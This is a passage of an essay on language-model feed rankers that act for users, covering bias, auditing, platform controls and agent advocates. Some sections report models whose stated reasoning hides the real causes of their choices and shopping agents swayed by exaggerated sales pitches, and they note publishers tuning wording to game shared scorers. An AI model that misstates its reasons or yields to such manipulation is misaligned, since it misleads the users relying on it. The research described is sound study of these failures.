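A personal filter can also harm people more directly. Hogg and colleagues warn that middleware could make harassment easier, for example by helping someone find every post by a person they want to attack. Filters can also bury the wrong posts. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite reports from members of minority groups who quoted racist abuse to condemn it, only for platforms to mistake their posts for hate speech. A scorer told to reduce hostility could make the same mistake. Ana would never know what she had missed, and the people who wrote those posts would lose readers without knowing why.

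### When other people's interests should override the user's

Lazar and colleagues propose that a recommender should represent relevant societal values as well as the user's own preferences. They argue that serving each person's short-term wishes can produce a result most people would have rejected in advance.

Suppose that 1,000 residents of Ana's town each follow a feed of furious posts about the council. Each resident's feed is worth 1 point to that resident, but the quarrels it causes cost every resident 0.01 points. If all of them follow such feeds, each person's total is

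$$1 - 1{,}000 \times 0.01 = -9$$

Everyone would be better off if all the furious feeds disappeared. But a resident who gives up only her own loses 1 point and gains back 0.01, so she has no selfish reason to do it. A thousand intermediaries that carried out their users' wishes perfectly would leave the town in this same position.

It is difficult to settle who should decide which societal values count. One of the eight categories in the X experiment is opposition to cross-party cooperation, yet a campaigner may reasonably think a particular cross-party deal is worse than no deal. The rule that a post had to express at least four categories protects most simple disagreement of this kind. But a company or government could apply the same method with its own list, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recognise the danger that either might use value-based ranking to impose values on people.

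The case for overriding Ana's settings is strongest when they would harm particular people. For example, the program should refuse to help her find someone to harass. The case is weaker when the aim is a general good such as civil debate, because people disagree about what that requires and Ana contributes very little to the problem.

The program can often persuade Ana without overriding her. The residents in the example would all gain from a joint agreement, so the program could offer her a setting that reduces furious posts about the council only after 500 of her neighbours have also accepted it. She would then give up something she enjoys in exchange for a real improvement. The choice would still be hers, but the setting would work only if enough of her neighbours used compatible programs.

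A program can also give societal values some influence while making the feed only slightly worse for the user. It could rank posts by civility when their scores are nearly equal, since such small differences are unreliable, and keep the order by score when the differences are larger. This would extend the tie-breaking rule that Milli and colleagues tried. Ana could turn the rule off if she disagreed with it.

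## Keeping the new ranker open to inspection and correction

Ana can turn off a tie-breaking rule only if she knows it exists and can see what it does. One objection to any intermediary built on a language model is that it adds a second opaque system. Ana distrusts X's recommender partly because she can't inspect it, but she can't inspect the language model that now ranks her posts either. X's recommender also still selects the posts her program receives.

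The objection is right about some parts of her program and wrong about others.

| Part | Can Ana read it? | Can she predict what it will do? | Can she change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's selection of posts | Partly, in the published code | No | Only indirectly, by following, muting and reacting |
| Value weights | Yes | The direction, but not the size of the effect | Yes |
| Written profile | Yes | Roughly | Yes |
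| Scorer | Its labels, but not how it reached them | Only by trying examples | By correcting labels or switching models |
| Weighted sum and hard limits | Yes | Exactly, once the posts have labels | Yes |
| Model that orders the whole list | Only the finished order | Poorly | Only by rewording the instruction |

Ana can change the weights in her own program and run test posts through it, which she can't do with X's live ranker even though X has published its formula and weights.

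The scorer is harder to inspect. It calculates each label from billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them why a post got a 4 for caring instead of a 3. But Ana can read the post and decide whether 4 is reasonable. A model that orders the whole list directly gives her no labels to check. If it ranks a useful post 190th, she can't tell whether the error came from how it interpreted the post, how it interpreted her instruction or the length of the list.

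### The order in which posts arrive

A ranker should give the same result whatever order it receives the posts in. Bito, Ren and He (2026) tested this in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* by giving three small models the same 25 films or books in 20 shuffled orders. They took the rankings from the models' probabilities instead of generated text, so only the input order could change the result. The average Kendall's tau between rankings was between 0.58 and 0.70, so on average two rankings put about 15% to 21% of pairs in opposite orders.

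Larger models have the same problem, and longer lists make it worse. In *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025), the same researchers reversed the input to Llama 3.3 70B. Tau was 0.67 for lists of 10 films and 0.47 for lists of 30, although randomness in the model's answers may explain some of the disagreement. A program that cuts 200 posts to 40 and has a model order those 40 could face a similar problem.

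The direction of the bias varies. In the 2026 experiment, Llama 3.2 3B favoured items near the end of the input, while *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 ranked the correct item higher when it came first. Either bias matters to Ana because her program receives posts in X's order, and if it passes them to the model in that order, X's ranking can influence hers.

Bito and colleagues compared several remedies.

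| Method, for 25 items | Times the model runs | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the list once | 1 | 0.58–0.70 |
| Combine rankings of three shuffled lists | 3 | 0.72–0.80 |
| Pick one item, reshuffle the rest and repeat | 25 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Estimate the position bias and correct for it | Up to 10, after calibration | 0.06–0.12 |

The correction method's top five most often included an item the user later chose, so a developer who tested only accuracy might have chosen this method. But its rankings were by far the least stable. *Prompt-Based LLMs for Position Bias-Aware Reranking in Personalized Recommendations* (2025) found that the simplest remedy, telling the model to ignore position, did not improve GPT-4o's rankings.

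Scoring each post in a separate request avoids the problem, because the model never receives a list. Labelling 20 posts per request to save money could bring it back. These experiments used products, films and books, not social media posts, and none used the newest models, so the size of the effect in Ana's feed is unknown. Her program can measure it by shuffling the posts.

### Polished writing, popular items and author names

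If a neighbour and a chatbot each write a post explaining the same planning decision, a language model may favour the chatbot's version because of its style. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed an experiment in which five models chose between human and machine descriptions of the same products, research papers and films. Each model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time.

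The re-analysis also tested whether each model favoured its own writing. Across 21,828 choices, the advantage was 1.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and an advantage much above 4 points is unlikely. The models mostly shared a preference for machine-written text, so a second model might repeat the first one's mistake. These were older models, but *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) reports a similar preference when models judge summaries, including those written by other models.

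Developers may be able to reduce this bias. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) studied the smaller models that search engines use to find relevant passages. One model strongly favoured human text after training on human-written passages and favoured machine text after training on a machine-written version of the same collection. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) suggests one cause. In the training data, relevant passages differ from irrelevant ones in features such as fluency, and machine text differs from human text in similar ways.

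The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that off-the-shelf language models often favour popular items less than conventional recommenders do, but can also amplify popularity bias. In one test in *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025), less popular items made up 15.4% of the models' correct predictions and 40.0% of their wrong ones; in another, the figures were 38.6% and 44.5%. This suggests that the models made more mistakes with less popular items, which isn't quite the same as preferring popular ones. Ana's program can at least remove like counts before it sends posts to the scorer.

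It can also remove authors' names. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that models' scores for a text changed with the author label attached to it. For the judges Sol and Argon, 57% and 62% of the bias was the same from one text to another, compared with only 19% for Sonnet. An operator therefore couldn't correct Sonnet's scores just by subtracting a fixed amount for each label. Ana may still want more posts from her friends, but ordinary code can identify their accounts without showing names to the scorer.

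### Political leaning

In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on real posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit. In each trial, a model received 100 random posts and picked ten. The researchers ran 100 trials for every combination of model, platform and six instructions, which gave 54,000 picks. The models received only the text of the posts.

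In the sample from X, authors classed as left-leaning wrote 17.9% of the available posts but about 27% of those picked, while right-leaning authors wrote 43.4% of the available posts and about 39% of those picked. On these averages, right-leaning authors still wrote more of the picked posts than left-leaning ones, although Pagan and colleagues describe the shift as inverting the platform's political composition. The bias towards left-leaning authors almost disappeared when the instruction asked for popular posts, and was largest when it asked for posts that would generate debate. The researchers used two other language models to infer the authors' politics, which left more than a third unclassified.

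The study also reports that all three models preferred polarising posts. On a polarisation scale from 0 to 1, the posts they picked scored 0.15 higher than the available posts when the instruction asked for informative content, and 0.21 higher when it was "Rank these posts." However, the same classifier supplied both the polarisation scores and the topic labels, and the average polarisation score on each platform was close to the share of posts about news and social issues: 0.45 and 45% on X, 0.80 and 78% on Bluesky, and 0.82 and 82% on Reddit. The apparent preference for polarising posts may partly be a preference for news over posts about daily life. The study also didn't test people with the same instructions, and they might have made similar choices.

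Even so, the result for the shortest instruction matters for written profiles, because the model still has to decide how to rank anything Ana leaves out. If her profile doesn't mention posts about friends' daily lives, the model may rank them below news. A detailed profile could reduce such biases or make them worse, but the experiment didn't test this because it didn't personalise the instructions. There is less evidence about cultural bias in feeds. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research showing that language models tend to promote Western values in what they write, but this doesn't show how much the same tendency affects value labels.

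### Whether an explanation gives the real reason

Ana can ask a language model why it hid a post and edit her profile in response. Lazar and colleagues count this as an advantage over current recommenders, though they concede that the model's stated reasoning is "not perfectly faithful". An explanation is faithful if it gives the actual cause of the choice.

A model's stated reasoning may leave out the cause of its decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives the example of a hiring decision that depends on hints about an applicant's background, which the reasoning never mentions. The paper proposes an automated way to find such hidden factors. One model generates possible influences on the decision, and software creates inputs that differ only in the factor being tested. If the decision changes and the stated reasoning never mentions the factor, it is a hidden bias.

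Ana could instead ask what would have to change for the post to appear. According to *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), models often suggest changes so large that they would obviously work, which reveals little. When they suggest smaller changes, the answers can be misleading. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at naming changes that altered their own decisions. But one way of prompting made the explanations more like those people would give and less faithful, so a convincing explanation may be a worse guide to what the model did.

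A true explanation can also be incomplete. Suppose the program hides a post about tomorrow's vote because the post is angry and because Ana has already seen two posts from the same account. If its explanation includes only the anger, she may lower the penalty for anger and find that the post stays hidden. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) analyses this problem for refused requests, where fixing one reason for the refusal does nothing if another remains. It also cites research in which judges did little better than chance at noticing that a justification was incomplete.

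Asking the model to explain its ranking may change the ranking. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites evidence that asking a model for an explanation can make its predictions less accurate. The program could rank the posts first and ask for explanations afterwards, but the model would then be explaining a list it had already made.

The weighted sum doesn't have this problem, because the displayed labels and weights produced the score. For anything that a language model decides, including the labels, Ana should treat the explanation as a guess and test it. She can remove the supposed cause from the post and run the ranker again. If the explanation for hiding the post is that it insulted someone, a version without the insult should move up.

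### Changes that nobody announces

An operator that rents a language model from another company may not control when the model changes. If the company updates the model behind a name such as "latest", Ana's feed can change suddenly, and she might blame X or her own settings. Pagan and colleagues warn that model updates could also alter their findings.

Nobody seems to have studied how often this happens to feed rankers. The closest evidence comes from Żatuchin's re-analysis. In two runs of the same test on the same day, GPT-3.5 chose the first-listed film description 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other. The experimenters had used a date-stamped version of the model, so specifying a version may not guarantee stable behaviour. The records don't show what caused the difference.

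An operator could detect such changes by having the scorer label the same 200 public posts every week. It should first run the scorer twice on one day to measure ordinary variation. If 4% of labels differ between those two runs and 15% differ a week later, the scorer has probably changed. The operator should then tell users and offer the old version if it is still available.

Running an open model on its own computers gives the operator more control, because no other company can alter its copy. But a model that stays the same for years will eventually misread new slang and current events.

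### Checks that an owner or auditor can run

Ana, or an auditor working for many users, can find many of the scorer's errors by changing its inputs and comparing the results. Neither of them needs to understand its internal calculations to do this.

| Check | What should happen | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the weight on caring | No post falls below one with a lower caring label | Wrong labels |
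| Shuffle the posts and rank them again | The order stays nearly the same | A bias that ignores position |
| Score the posts with a second model | Large disagreements are rare | Biases that both models share |
| Log demoted posts and the reasons | Every demotion has a label or rule behind it | Posts that never reached the program |
| Fix the model version and retest it | Labels for the reference posts stay stable | Errors that were there from the start |

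Changing one weight works best with stored labels, because then nothing else changes. If a language model orders the list, Ana can add a sentence about gardening to her profile and check whether the political posts keep their order. She should first run the old profile twice to see how much the order changes without the new sentence.

When two scorers disagree, a person still has to read the post, because the majority can be wrong. To check whether the scorers share a preference for machine-written text, an auditor could have a chatbot rewrite 50 human-written posts without changing their meaning. The labels should stay about the same. If the rewritten versions consistently score higher for "informative", both scorers may be rewarding style.

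The log should record each demoted post's labels, its position before and after ranking, the rule or weight that moved it, and the model version. Ana can then trace a mistake weeks later. The log also stores other people's posts, some of them private, so the program should keep it on her device and delete old entries.

Few users will do any of this themselves. But most of these checks concern the shared scorer, so one independent audit can serve everyone who uses it.

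### Reading a sample of the hidden posts

The errors that matter most are hard to notice, because Ana never sees the posts her program wrongly hides. Suppose the program collects 270 posts and shows her 20. She asks for a random 50 of the other 250, reads them and finds 5 she would have wanted. If the sample is typical, 10% of the hidden posts, or about 25, were worth showing.

A sample of 50 leaves considerable uncertainty. A standard formula for proportions, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% range. With $\hat p = 0.1$, $n = 50$ and $z = 1.96$, it is

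$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

This gives a range of 4.3% to 21.4%, so Ana missed between 11 and 53 posts. If she repeats the check for four weeks and again finds that she wants one in ten of the hidden posts she checks, the range narrows to about 16 to 37 posts per feed.

Even a good ranker could leave out 25 posts that Ana wants, because the feed has only 20 places. So Ana also needs to judge the 20 posts it showed her. The program should mix them with the sample and hide which are which, so that she doesn't favour the ones it chose. If she wants 15 of the 20, better ranking could have improved only five places. If she wants just 4, the program gave 16 places to posts she didn't want while ranking about 25 better ones too low to be shown. Choosing at random would have given her about 2 posts she wanted, so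 the program would be only slightly better.

She can then use the log to trace the five posts she found. One might have a wrong label because the scorer made an error. Another might have accurate labels but concern something she never gave any weight, which means her value model is incomplete. A third might have tied with dozens of others and kept the low position X gave it. Each problem needs a different correction, and nobody could tell which from a general complaint about a bad feed.

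Random samples often miss rare mistakes. If three of the 250 hidden posts were urgent, a sample of 50 would contain none of them about half the time. Ana should search the hidden posts by keyword for anything she must not miss. Neither method can find posts that X never supplied.

### A profile the user can take elsewhere

If Ana finds too many errors, she may want to switch to another program without starting again. *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes profiles that users can inspect, revise and carry between services. Its "user-controlled intent layer" contains lasting preferences as well as temporary wishes, exceptions and limits on what a service may do for the user.

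The proposal combines three forms of storage. Ordinary language lets the user read and edit the profile. Structured fields record details such as when a statement applies and where it came from. Lists of numbers called embeddings help software find matching content quickly, but people can't read or correct them. One entry in Ana's profile might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | Show fewer posts about the hospital merger |
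| Source | Ana wrote this on 3 October |
| Applies to | Social media feeds, but not newspapers |
| Ends | 1 November |
| Who may use it | Her feed ranker, for ranking only |

The source field shows whether Ana said something or a program inferred it. The end date keeps a temporary wish from being treated as permanent. A separate book recommendation service would never receive this entry.

Liu and colleagues argue that portability is shallow without such controls. Users should also be able to share part of a profile, withdraw access and check how services have used it. A readable profile that covers someone's news, shopping and health could expose far more than a platform's separate records do, and could help a service infer things that person never disclosed. Withdrawing access is hard to enforce, since Ana can't easily verify that a company has deleted its copy of her profile or anything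 learned from it.

The paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't test a working system. Moving the text of a profile to a new service is easier than preserving its effect on ranking. Two scorers may score the same post differently on "explains things clearly", and a weight of 0.5 means little if the new service uses another scale. Embeddings made for one model generally don't work with another. Along with her profile, Ana could bring 50 public posts, each marked "more" or "less", and test a new service on them before trusting it with her feed.

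### When the substitution is still a gain

Nobody can yet fully explain a language model's judgement, though a person's judgement is often hard to explain too. An opaque ranker can still be an improvement if Ana can stop using it, if it ranks content by an objective she has stated, and if she can find its errors.

A browser extension is the easiest ranker to leave, because Ana can switch it off and see X's order again, or install another extension and import her profile. It is much harder to leave an agent that chooses almost everything she reads and stores its knowledge of her only in embeddings. She would lose years of corrections by switching, so she might stay with a poor ranker, as many people do with platforms.

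The ranker must pursue the user's objective in practice as well as in its settings. A program that accepts a request for "more local news" but also ranks for watch time has the same fault as X's recommender, whatever its operator says. Finding errors requires access to the hidden posts and the labels, and permission to run tests. Both would also make it harder for an operator to favour its own interests unnoticed.

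An extension that uses stored labels, visible weights and a log of demoted posts can meet all three conditions. Its scorer will still make many mistakes, and X will still choose the inventory, but Ana can find and correct some of those mistakes. A program that sends her instruction to an unnamed model, returns 20 posts and discards the other 250 might give her a better feed on a particular day. But if the feed later got worse, she couldn't tell whether the cause was X, the model or her own instruction.

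## Who the intermediary works for, and who will try to influence it

The operator of Ana's ranker can change it overnight, after she has tested it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (2025) that xAI, Musk's AI company, rewrote the standing instructions of its Grok chatbot in July 2025 so that it would assume some information from the media was biased. If Ana's scorer ran on a model with that instruction, it might give newspaper reports lower labels for "informative" even though she hadn't changed her weights or profile.

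Whether an operator has a reason to interfere depends largely on who pays it. Ana's program could belong to the platform, to an independent company or non-profit, to an AI company whose assistant does the ranking, or to Ana herself.

| Operator | Who pays | What it could gain by bending the ranking | What it learns about Ana | How easily she can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Mostly advertisers | More viewing time and advertising revenue | Her requests, on top of everything she does on the site | She can ignore the control, but leaving the ranking means leaving the network |
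| Independent company or non-profit | Subscribers, donors or sponsors | Payments from publishers, or support for a cause | Her value model and the posts it ranks | Easily, if she can export her profile |
| AI company | Subscribers, business customers and possibly advertisers or sellers | Commission, or sales of its own products | Possibly everything she discusses with the assistant | With difficulty, if its knowledge of her comes from years of conversation |
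| Ana, on her own device | Ana, in equipment and effort | Nothing | Nothing leaves the device unless she uses an outside model | She already has all the files |

An operator wouldn't need to spoil Ana's feed to profit from it. Suppose a publisher pays for its posts to receive one extra point for caring. By the earlier estimate, labelling errors already put the gap between two posts' scores off by about 2.9 points under Ana's weights. Without the payment, the publisher's post would rank above an equally good rival half the time. With the payment, it would do so about 63% of the time:

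$$\Phi\left(\frac{1}{2.9}\right) \approx 0.63$$

Here $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below the value in brackets. Ana wouldn't notice this while reading 20 posts a day. An auditor who compared about 100 pairs of equally good posts would probably notice it, but only if they knew which publishers to check. The operator would have to hide the extra point in the labels, since Ana can check the weighted sum herself.

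Motives can be political as well as financial. Nature Asia describes an independent experiment with 4,965 active X users in 2023, in which the algorithmic feed's effects on political attitudes persisted after people returned to a chronological feed. Earlier large experiments had found little change when people switched the algorithm off, but couldn't rule out that the algorithm had already influenced those users. An operator with a political aim might therefore have a lasting effect on users' attitudes with a modest bias.

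Independent operators have the fewest conflicts of interest at first, but they may acquire some when money runs short. The volunteers who host Bluesky's feeds already struggle to pay for servers. An operator short of money might accept a publisher's offer it would otherwise refuse, and a non-profit's largest donor may care which political posts people see.

### What the platforms now let users set

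The platforms have far more money than these volunteers and have begun to offer similar controls. The table draws on Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025, updated 2026), Meta's *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads* (2026), a YouTube help page, MacRumors' *X Rolls Out AI-Powered Custom Timelines for Premium Users* (2026), and Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026).

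| Control | What users can set | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram: Your Algorithm | More or less of a topic, including topics they type in | Available in English |
| Threads: Your Algo | More or less of a topic | Lasts one, three or seven days; launched in five countries |
| YouTube: custom feed | One written prompt, such as a request for guided meditations under ten minutes | US only, in English; expires after 30 days without use |
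| X: Custom Timelines | Extra timelines, with more than 75 topics to choose from | Launched for paying users on iPhones |
| X: Snooze Topics | Topics to keep out of the "For You" feed | Lasts 24 hours |

Instagram also shows users an AI-written summary of the topics that influence their recommendations, and labels some posts with the interest behind the recommendation, such as "From Running". This gives Ana a partial view of the platform's value model and a way to correct it. She can ask for more local politics, but not for calmer explanations and fewer insults about it, because the control only accepts topics. She could ask for that in YouTube's prompt, which accepts whole sentences, but only for a feed separate from her main one.

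The Instagram control omits other things that users might ask for. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* notes that they can't ask for fewer ads. *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (Bell, 2026) points out that they can't ask for more posts from accounts they follow, although who wrote a post mattered most to people who rearranged their own feeds for Goyal and colleagues. To keep a preference in effect on Threads, Ana would have to renew it at least once a week.

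Platform controls have advantages that her extension lacks. They work in phone apps, and the company can search its whole inventory for matching posts. When an Instagram user changes a topic, the change applies in the main feed, in short videos and on the Explore page.

The request still enters a system with other aims. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* explains that the ranking stage typically orders items by how likely the user is to engage with them, such as by liking or saving them. HotNews.ro's *Rețelele sociale vor să ne facă un „cadou”*, a Romanian overview of such tools, concludes that the user's instruction is only one of the signals the platform uses and that the platform keeps control.

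YouTube's custom feed also depends on tracking what people do. According to Thurrott's *YouTube Launches AI-Powered Custom Feed in the US*, users must have their watch and search history turned on. YouTube adds the videos they watch in the feed to that history, so these videos may influence their ordinary recommendations. The company says it is closely monitoring the feature's effect on views, watch time and revenue, with good reason, since creators' income depends on these figures. But if a control made people more satisfied while cutting their viewing by a fifth, YouTube would see the lost revenue immediately and might never see the benefit.

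A platform may also profit from the requests themselves. EMARKETER's *Instagram's Your Algorithm gives users more feed control, raising stakes for advertisers* suggests that the tool could increase the time people spend on Instagram, which EMARKETER expects to stay flat at 17 minutes a day through 2027. It adds that the tool could eventually help marketers understand users better.

X has been slower to offer controls in ordinary language. Social Media Today quotes Musk as promising that "By November or certainly December" users would be able to adjust their feed by asking Grok. Roboin reports that in June 2026 X's head of product, Nikita Bier, showed a prototype that turned a written request into sliders for topics such as science and sports. Bier doubted that users could express their preferences this way or that X could turn them into a good feed. He also asked whether X should show a post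 about an earthquake or a terrorist attack to someone who had opted out of news. Any operator has to answer that question, but Ana's program could let her choose in advance whether to receive emergency alerts.

### Whether the platforms' controls work

There seem to be no finished independent tests of the new Instagram, Threads, YouTube and X controls. The Engadget reporter found that Instagram's recommendations adjusted surprisingly quickly after a change of topics, although the system labelled a skiing clip as snowboarding. One person's experience can't show how often the control works or how long its effects last.

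The closest systematic evidence comes from a study of TikTok, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers created accounts on simulated Android phones and controlled them with software. Each account first searched for a topic (cooking, fitness or sports betting) and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in its "For You" feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest.

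The researchers then made copies of the account with the same viewing history, so any later difference would come from what each copy did. Over the next 200 videos, some copies skipped everything. Others watched videos on the topic and then marked them "Not Interested". In the final 200, half the copies went back to watching videos on the topic, and the other half continued as before. The researchers repeated the procedure five times for each topic.

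Skipping videos on a topic and marking them "Not Interested" both reduced the topic's share of the feed, and the button was usually more effective. But users can reach the button only through the share menu or by holding a finger on the video, so many may not know it exists. When accounts started watching the topic again, it often came to dominate their feeds, more commonly for cooking and fitness than for betting.

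This return could be reasonable for someone who has regained an interest in cooking, but for someone trying to avoid dieting videos, a few weak moments can undo what they told TikTok. The accounts had no wishes of their own, so the experiment can't show which case is more common. It does show that "Not Interested" often has no lasting priority over what the user watches. A user-value intermediary could give it that priority by storing the statement separately.

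Findings like these can go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reran earlier tests after three years and found significant changes. The results also depended strongly on how the researchers set up the accounts. Audits of Instagram's control would need to be repeated regularly, just as audits of Ana's own ranker do.

*Curating your Feed* (Gauthier, 2026), a registered trial, may provide a better test. It will recruit between 1,000 and 5,000 American Instagram users aged 18 to 35. The researchers will show a randomly chosen half how to use two of the app's built-in tools. About six weeks later, they will measure both groups' experience of Instagram, well-being and political attitudes, along with the content they saw. Comparing the groups will show the effect of teaching people about the tools, which matters because few people use such controls unprompted.

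The Next Web (2026) reports that Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, wants to turn its Your Algorithm control from a setting into a central part of the app. His prototypes include buttons beneath each short video for requesting more or fewer like it. If he succeeds, many people may see no reason to install an outside program, even though Instagram would still choose what they can ask for.

### Agents that answer to the user

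Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar argue in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) that this arrangement would become more dangerous once software acts for people across the internet. They classify intermediaries by whether they represent one side or deal with both, whose interests they serve, and how far they determine what the two sides can do. For example, a lawyer represents one client and acts for that client's benefit, while a platform deals with both users and sellers, profits from each and sets the rules for both.

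An agent run by such a company would keep this position and know Ana far better. Current recommenders work from statistical patterns across huge numbers of people, and a targeted advertisement rarely changes what any one person does. An agent that had handled Ana's shopping, reading and correspondence could choose arguments suited to her. She would also have fewer chances to notice a bad recommendation, because she would no longer look through the alternatives herself.

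Kapoor and colleagues expect companies to build such "platform agents" by default. Platforms already have the users, the data and the money, and they can buy or obstruct smaller rivals. Newer AI companies have reason to seek the same position.

Their alternative is an "agent advocate", which acts only for its user and has no competing obligations to a platform. It would run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. It could combine feeds from several networks, detect attempts to track the user and make it easier to switch services. It could also decide which articles are worth a small payment, a decision that often takes a person more effort than the article is worth. These payments matter to creators, who would otherwise lose advertising income when an agent reads their work for someone else.

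They want governments to support advocates with public computing power and with capable models that no platform owns. They also call for open technical standards and for rules that stop platforms from shutting advocates out.

The argument is right about the conflict of interest, but changing the operator may not remove it for long. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a company could start with a loyal agent and later follow the same incentives as the platforms. They also accept that people may prefer a platform's agent for its convenience, and that many earlier attempts to decentralise the internet failed. They reply that loyalty is a matter of degree and that it is worth moving as far towards advocates as is safely possible.

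A subscription could cover the cost of scoring posts for a feed ranker, so the operator wouldn't have to sell places in the feed. The earlier estimates put scoring for two sessions a day at between 50 cents and $8 a month when the model labels posts in batches. An agent that searches many sites for each request would cost more, and its operator would be more tempted to accept payment from sellers.

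### Many operators, few models

Even an honest operator usually relies on somebody else's model. If Ana can choose among 50 intermediaries and 40 of them use the same scoring model, those 40 will share its mistakes. The company that supplies the model could also affect all 40 at once by raising its prices, changing the model or withdrawing access.

Kapoor and colleagues think commercial models behind a paid interface are too fragile to build agent advocates on. They prefer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But they warn that a platform company may forbid, in its model's licence, using the model to draw revenue away from the company's own services, and that Chinese models have to comply with the Chinese government's rules.

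Ana's operator can guard against a sudden change by one supplier by keeping a tested replacement model from another company ready. This helps less with weaknesses that many models share, such as the preference for machine-written text.

Shared models also make manipulation easier. A publisher who discovers wording that a widely used model scores highly can reach everyone whose program uses that model. Open weights can even help the publisher, who can download the model and test thousands of versions in private before posting the best one.

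### When platforms compete to persuade an agent

In *The User Asks, Platforms Compete*, Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), from Tsinghua University and the Chinese technology company Tencent, simulated a market in which six platforms try to win over a user's agent. The agent passes a shopping request to all six, and each returns one product and a short explanation of why it suits the user. The agent ranks the best three, and the simulated user buys one or none.

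The researchers based the requests on Amazon reviews of musical instruments, video games and sports goods. For each request, they chose a product that a real customer had rated at least four out of five, which they call the target, and had a language model write a request that the product would satisfy. Neither the platforms nor the agent knew which product was the target.

Asking all six platforms raised the target's chance of being among the candidates from about a fifth to almost nine tenths, compared with entering one platform at random. Purchases of the target rose by a factor of between 4.2 and 4.8. But the size of this gain follows mainly from the design. Each product belonged to one platform, with a 10% chance of a copy on each of the others, and the simulation forced a platform that carried the target to consider it 80% of the time. From these numbers alone, the chance that the forced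 step supplies the target is

$$0.8 \times \frac{1 + 5 \times 0.1}{6} = 20\%$$

for one platform, and

$$1 - (1 - 0.8)(1 - 0.1 \times 0.8)^5 \approx 87\%$$

for all six. Someone who already knows which shop sells good guitars would gain much less.

More choice didn't always help. When the researchers increased the number of platforms from 6 to 24, the target became about 8 percentage points more likely to be a candidate but 13.6 points less likely to make the list of three, and purchases fell by 13 points. Lengthening the list from one place to six showed the user the target far more often but raised purchases by only about 2 points. Almost all the extra places were near the bottom, so competition for first place remained just as strong.

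The persuasion experiment used three styles of explanation. Strict platforms emphasised evidence and limitations, and balanced ones described benefits and drawbacks. Exaggerating platforms wrote confident, selectively positive explanations and could play down problems but not invent facts about the product. Two of the six platforms used each style, so each style would get a third of the first places if style made no difference.

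Exaggerating platforms won between 73% and 78% of first places. In a test where every platform carried the same products, the exaggerated version won 97.5% of the cases in which platforms with different styles had offered the top-ranked product. Because the product was identical, the agent was responding to the explanation.

### Checking claims against what happened

The researchers then let the agent keep a record of each platform's past claims. After a purchase, a model compared the explanation with a simulated user review and recorded whether the review supported it. The agent kept up to ten of these notes for each platform and used them when ranking new offers.

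The notes recorded how honest the platform had been, not how satisfied the user was. In one case, a platform recommended a speaker for a guitar but warned that it was designed for bass and might sound different. The user disliked the sound and returned the speaker, but the platform still received a high mark because its warning had been correct. Platforms that exaggerated got high marks after 41.5% of purchases, compared with 76.1% for strict platforms and 86.3% for balanced ones.

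With these records, the exaggerating platforms' share of first places fell to between 36% and 41%. Purchases of the target rose by about 5.8 percentage points. The researchers repeated the test on sports goods with four models, each of which ranked the products, chose for the user and judged the claims.

| Model | Exaggerating platforms' first places, without records | With records | Change in purchases of the target |
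|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.1% | 40.2% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.9% | 48.7% | +1.3 points |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 64.3% | 33.8% | +2.2 points |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.7% | 22.0% | +1.8 points |

All four models favored exaggerated explanations at first, though GLM-5.2 was much less susceptible than the others. An operator's choice of model therefore matters, but in this test records reduced the bias in every model.

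The market was much simpler than a real one. A language model played the customers and wrote their reviews, and in the main experiments the same model played the agent and the platforms. The platforms never changed their style. A real seller could describe cheap goods accurately for months and then exaggerate about an expensive one, or start again under a new name. Hong and colleagues recognise that platforms may adapt, and that an agent must distinguish a platform with a bad record from one with hardly any record.

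Ana's program could apply this idea to her feed by noting which accounts write headlines that their articles don't support, and she could press a button when a post disappoints her. But she usually learns less about a post's claims by reading it than a guitarist learns about a shop's claims by using the speaker it sold. If a post falsely states what the council decided, she may believe it and never press the button.

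Other experiments suggest that wording influences both software and people. Hong and colleagues cite ACES, a 2025 study in which a seller gained market share by changing product descriptions for AI shoppers. They also cite 2026 user studies by Rahman and colleagues, in which persuasive wording led people to choose worse options more often. Discount badges similarly influenced the agents that Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested. A human editor might therefore fall for some of the same tricks, but a seller can test many wordings much faster on software than on a person.

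### Text that misdirects the model, and writing for the scorer

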